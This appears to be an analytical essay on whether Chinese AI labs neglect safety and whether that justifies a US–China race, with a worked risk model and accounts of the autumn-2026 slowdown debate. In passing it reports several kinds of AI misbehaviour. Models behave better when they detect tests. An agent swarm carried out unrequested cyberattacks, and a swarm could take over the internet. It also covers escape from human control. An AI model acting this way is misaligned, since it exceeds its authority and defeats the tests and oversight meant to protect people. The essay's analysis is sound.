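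If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score overstates its safety. This problem now affects both American and Chinese models. It may also have biased older comparisons towards American models, which were already detecting tests when Chinese models mostly were not.

### The steps of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, five of the large Chinese developers did something new about safety.

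- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and said it would publish the weights and system cards within days, according to Tencent (2026). The card ran to 81 pages and included outside tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, wrote Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, as Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reported.
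- DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and released the weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

The terms of DeepSeek's test were fairly good. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed the fee in advance. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had complained that outside reviews across the industry were "far from independent". The timing was worse. If "0813" refers to a 13 August release, Concordia published its assessment more than three months later.

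Tencent and Moonshot provide the best evidence here against the forecast that Chinese labs would cut corners on safety. Both companies trained a model to be worse at something customers will pay for, while competing hard with each other and with American labs. That sacrifice was small, but publishing a system card requires even less. Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is harder to interpret, because a company may also do that in order to charge for the model.

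Zhipu's staged release may not have achieved much. According to the House committees' report, the safeguards on a Zhipu model were cheap to remove, and judging by the dates, that model was GLM-5.3. A staged release gives defenders some time to prepare, but if everyone eventually gets the weights, it only postpones the problem.

All of this is also very recent. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so none of this counted towards its 2026 grades. Thorbecke welcomes the trend but thinks it probably won't be enough.

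### Research and rules

Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited in *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast. The podcast also describes a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read American writing on AI safety every day and report on it. Many people in China clearly take the subject seriously, but university researchers write most of the papers, and their work does not oblige companies such as DeepSeek to do anything.

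The Chinese government can require labs to do safety work. In September 2026, a national standards committee released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which adds loss of control to its list of risks. The framework also warns that AI progress may start to accelerate itself, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* This looks like a change of emphasis, because an earlier issue of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The framework is a policy document, not a law, but officials have announced plans for legislation that would cover AI systems from development to use.

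Clark has criticised DeepSeek, but he has also argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, is more sceptical. *China Chatbot 26*, published in the project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, replied that a substantial part of the official safety tests checks whether a model agrees with the Communist Party's idea of safety. The regulator that sets the tests is under the Party's propaganda department. A Chinese lab could therefore spend a lot of money on "safety" that mostly goes towards stopping its model from discussing subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

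This is a good reason to judge the rules by how the models behave, and CAICT's own results fit the sceptics' view. When it tested AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, it found that their content was generally under control but that they behaved harmfully at high rates in other areas, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. The models did best on content, which the government has policed longest. A May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described a similar split, with safeguards against misuse improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates".

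A more hopeful reading of the same results is that if Chinese labs got good at controlling content because the government insisted on it, they might improve at other things once the government insists on those. CAICT already added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its standard tests in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Thorbecke also argues that a government so attached to control has little reason to let machines escape it. That seems right about the government's motive, but we still don't know whether the regulator could spot a dangerous model in time, or would hold one back if an American rival were about to release something better.

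### Inside the labs

These counts and tests don't show how many people work on safety at a Chinese lab, or what share of its computing power and budget they get. Those figures would be better evidence of how seriously a lab takes safety than the length of its system card. A company could raise its grade in the index by publishing a framework without hiring anyone.

Information about how Chinese labs are organised is little help in judging their safety work. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Some of that may make models safer, but most of it is what any developer does to make them better. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies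 about their safety teams, but of the three Chinese companies in the index, only Zhipu replied.

It would be even more useful to know how often each lab has delayed or cancelled a release because of a safety test, and who at the lab can require this. The institute's reviewers found no clear governance structure at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They also couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

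## Would racing follow if the claim were true?

Suppose Chinese labs were much more careless than American ones, and would stay that way until someone built superintelligence. An American who believed this would have a good reason to want the United States to build it first. That would be a reason to race only if racing didn't make American labs too careless themselves.

### A worked example with invented numbers

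Let *p* be the chance that the United States reaches superintelligence first, *a* the risk of a catastrophic accident if it does, and *c* the risk if China gets there first. The total accident risk is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real values. Without a race, *p* is 60%, *a* is 5% and *c* is 20%, which makes China four times as dangerous. The total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. Racing raises *p* to 90%, but haste also raises *a*.

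| Case | *p* | *a* | *c* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless China, no race | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Careless China, race with a little haste | 90% | 7% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Careless China, race with more haste | 90% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Careless China, race with a lot of haste | 90% | 12% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Careful China, no race | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Careful China, race with a little haste | 90% | 7% | 5% | 6.8% |

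Suppose China is careless, so that an American win carries 15 percentage points less risk than a Chinese one, and racing raises the American chance of winning from 60% to 90%. The better odds of an American win lower the overall risk by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. If haste adds five points to the American risk, the overall risk rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, and racing makes no difference. Racing helps if haste adds only two points and does harm if it adds seven. If China is as careful as the United States, racing has no safety benefit, and any haste increases the risk.

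Whether Chinese labs neglect safety matters a lot to the case for racing, but someone who proved that they do would still have to show that rushing American AI development adds little risk. Aschenbrenner seems to have thought it adds a lot, since he expected a tight race to leave developers no room to fix problems.

The table also holds *c* fixed, though China would probably hurry too. If a race raised the Chinese risk from 20% to 30%, the 8.3% in the second row would become 9.3%. Export controls might raise *p* without the US having to hurry. With *p* at 90% and *a* still at 5%, the total risk is 6.5%, lower than in any of the hurried races against a careless China. That assumes the controls don't push Chinese labs to cut corners to catch up.

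Some people also worry about authoritarian power. They care about the chance that China gets superintelligence and keeps control of it, which is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*). Racing cuts this chance from 32% to 8% if China is careless, and from 38% to 9.5% if China is careful. A China that is good at alignment is therefore slightly more frightening to them. They might accept even the race with a lot of haste, since it adds only 1.8 points of accident risk and lowers the chance of Chinese control by 24 points.

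Many prominent statements of the race argument take this form. In a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whichever countries lead can shape the rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

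### Is China racing?

All of this assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a race to a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that nobody could resist whoever held it) a "dangerous fiction". He co-wrote the research behind Transformer's investigation, which supports this view with evidence from Chinese policy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would require. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed economies as they spread.

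Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the story could become self-fulfilling. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

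This picture of China is slightly out of date. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* and found them less sure than before that China isn't pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to building it, according to a leaked transcript. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier on this, told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese labs talk about self-improving AI on earnings calls.

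Official plans can't rule out a secret project. The original Manhattan Project wasn't in any published American plan, and China is opaque enough that foreigners could miss a change of policy for some time. The lack of pooled computing power is better evidence, because a government can hide its intentions more easily than a huge data centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing had not started a crash programme by the spring of 2026. His case is weaker if the race argument depends only on ambitious companies being a few months behind.

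Chorzempa added that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They think American labs are working on the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can use the results. This supports the safety-neglect claim to some extent, since a lab that plans to borrow its safety methods will do less work of its own. But it also weakens the case for racing on that basis. If Chinese labs depend on American safety research, both countries' AI becomes more dangerous when American labs rush, and American labs could easily make Chinese AI safer by publishing good safety methods.

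### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is a mistake even on the racers' own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

On those premises, a government that is losing the race has good reason to attack before its rival finishes. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but the premises rule that out. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at such a scale. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the United States could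 well lose.

Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so quickly that rivals can't catch up, but people are also most likely to lose control of it when it improves that quickly. An AI that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably defeat the American one. Even if it stayed obedient, the few people giving it orders would have more power than Congress, the courts or the voters could check, which might destroy the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

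Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best, and each races only because it expects the other to. Reliable inspections can solve a trust dilemma by assuring each side that the other is holding back.

But this depends on how dangerous American officials think an American victory would be. An official who puts the accident risk at 1% and trusts the American government with the result may prefer winning to mutual restraint. An official with that preference is in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections won't remove the incentive to race. Believing that Chinese labs are careless also gives Americans more reason to want an agreement that binds China, but less confidence that China would honour it.

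Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This may be true of a secret government programme, but in late 2026 the most likely builders are companies that sell AI to the public and can use the same chips for customers and for research. Inspectors could count those chips and look for very large training runs but, as with Patel's satellites, a better algorithm would be hard to detect. It is quite possible both that racing is terrible and that nobody can verify an agreement to stop.

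### What safety rules cost

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who accepts that it matters who wins, assessed whether safety rules would give China the lead. He estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, giving it a lead of one or two years. The main bills of the time would have required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million for a model that cost $25 billion or more to train, or about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delays brought the figure closer to 1%.

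Alexander then allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. The United States' advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. By his conversion from computing power to time, that is a loss of three to six days. Selling China the advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to export would have cut the advantage to about two times. Some safety rules might help the United States compete, because security that stops a hostile AI from escaping a data centre also protects against Chinese spies.

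This is a convincing answer to people who say that America can't afford to test its models, but a weaker one to people who oppose a slowdown. Alexander admits that much stricter rules might one day cost enough to matter. A speed limit slows a company down directly, and the company can't make up the time by buying more chips. Less than a year later, the head of one of the leading American labs was asking for a speed limit.

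### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI abilities, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the model library Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, then coordinating limits among democracies, then seeking global coordination. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

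The essay also contains Amodei's plainest statement of the claim that Chinese labs neglect safety. He wrote that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Even if they avoided those risks, he added, they could dominate democracies militarily. He had been more tentative in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk only that "we have to worry" about unsafe Chinese AI. The stronger version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which is about an American company that failed to prevent such a risk. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

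He concludes from this that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A lead of months won't provide the year or two he wants, so he also seeks China's agreement and a bigger lead. He wants tighter limits on chips and distillation, which he says would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

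Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that the plan would hurt America in open-weight models, where China already leads, because inspections and recalls don't suit them, and that a slower America might also lose the race to superintelligence. Amodei's limit answers the second worry, at least on paper, because America would never give up more than its lead. In practice, somebody has to measure that lead. Bauschard asks what kind of lead counts, since one country could have the best model while the other has AI in more factories and drones. If officials can't agree on the size of the lead, they can't tell how long a pause is safe.

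Others suspected Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the proposal, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An analyst in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, went further, calling the proposal a way for the leaders to turn a short-term advantage into "lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock-market listing. David Sacks, who is not sympathetic to Beijing, also saw the proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture.

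Amodei's new rules would bind Anthropic too, as would the testing law he proposed in June, and Anthropic has already let in outside evaluators. A better Chinese objection came from Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. The two aims can coexist, as they did when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons they were still building, but they give Beijing a reason to doubt the offer.

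In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in November that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So even he thinks that competition with China would no longer justify continuing if the risk of an American accident were high enough.

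Some Chinese technologists make the race argument too: the other side can't be trusted with advanced AI, so ours had better build it. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, published a blog post in September predicting that AI would soon do his job as well as he can. He keeps working on it because other companies would build the same thing without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also made a grotesque comparison between Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI and Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu was speaking for himself, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor made him remove it. Zhang found that Chinese technologists online mostly agreed with him.

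### Talks between Trump and Xi

Meanwhile, the two governments had started talking. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That week Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

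Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence.

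Amodei had heard in 2025 that Chinese officials showed little interest in AI safety talks. By late 2026, Xi was publicly asking for more coordination than Trump wanted. That doesn't prove Xi would accept real limits, because the country that is behind gains most if both slow down, and he can call for human control without giving anything up. But the talks suggest that some cooperation can survive export controls, which supports Amodei's case against Xiang's objection.

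They are much weaker support for Katzke and Futerman's hope of a verified agreement, because a hotline requires neither inspectors nor a slowdown in either country's progress. Neither leader has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into his country's data centres, so the claim that China would break an agreed slowdown, like the same claim about the United States, remains untested.
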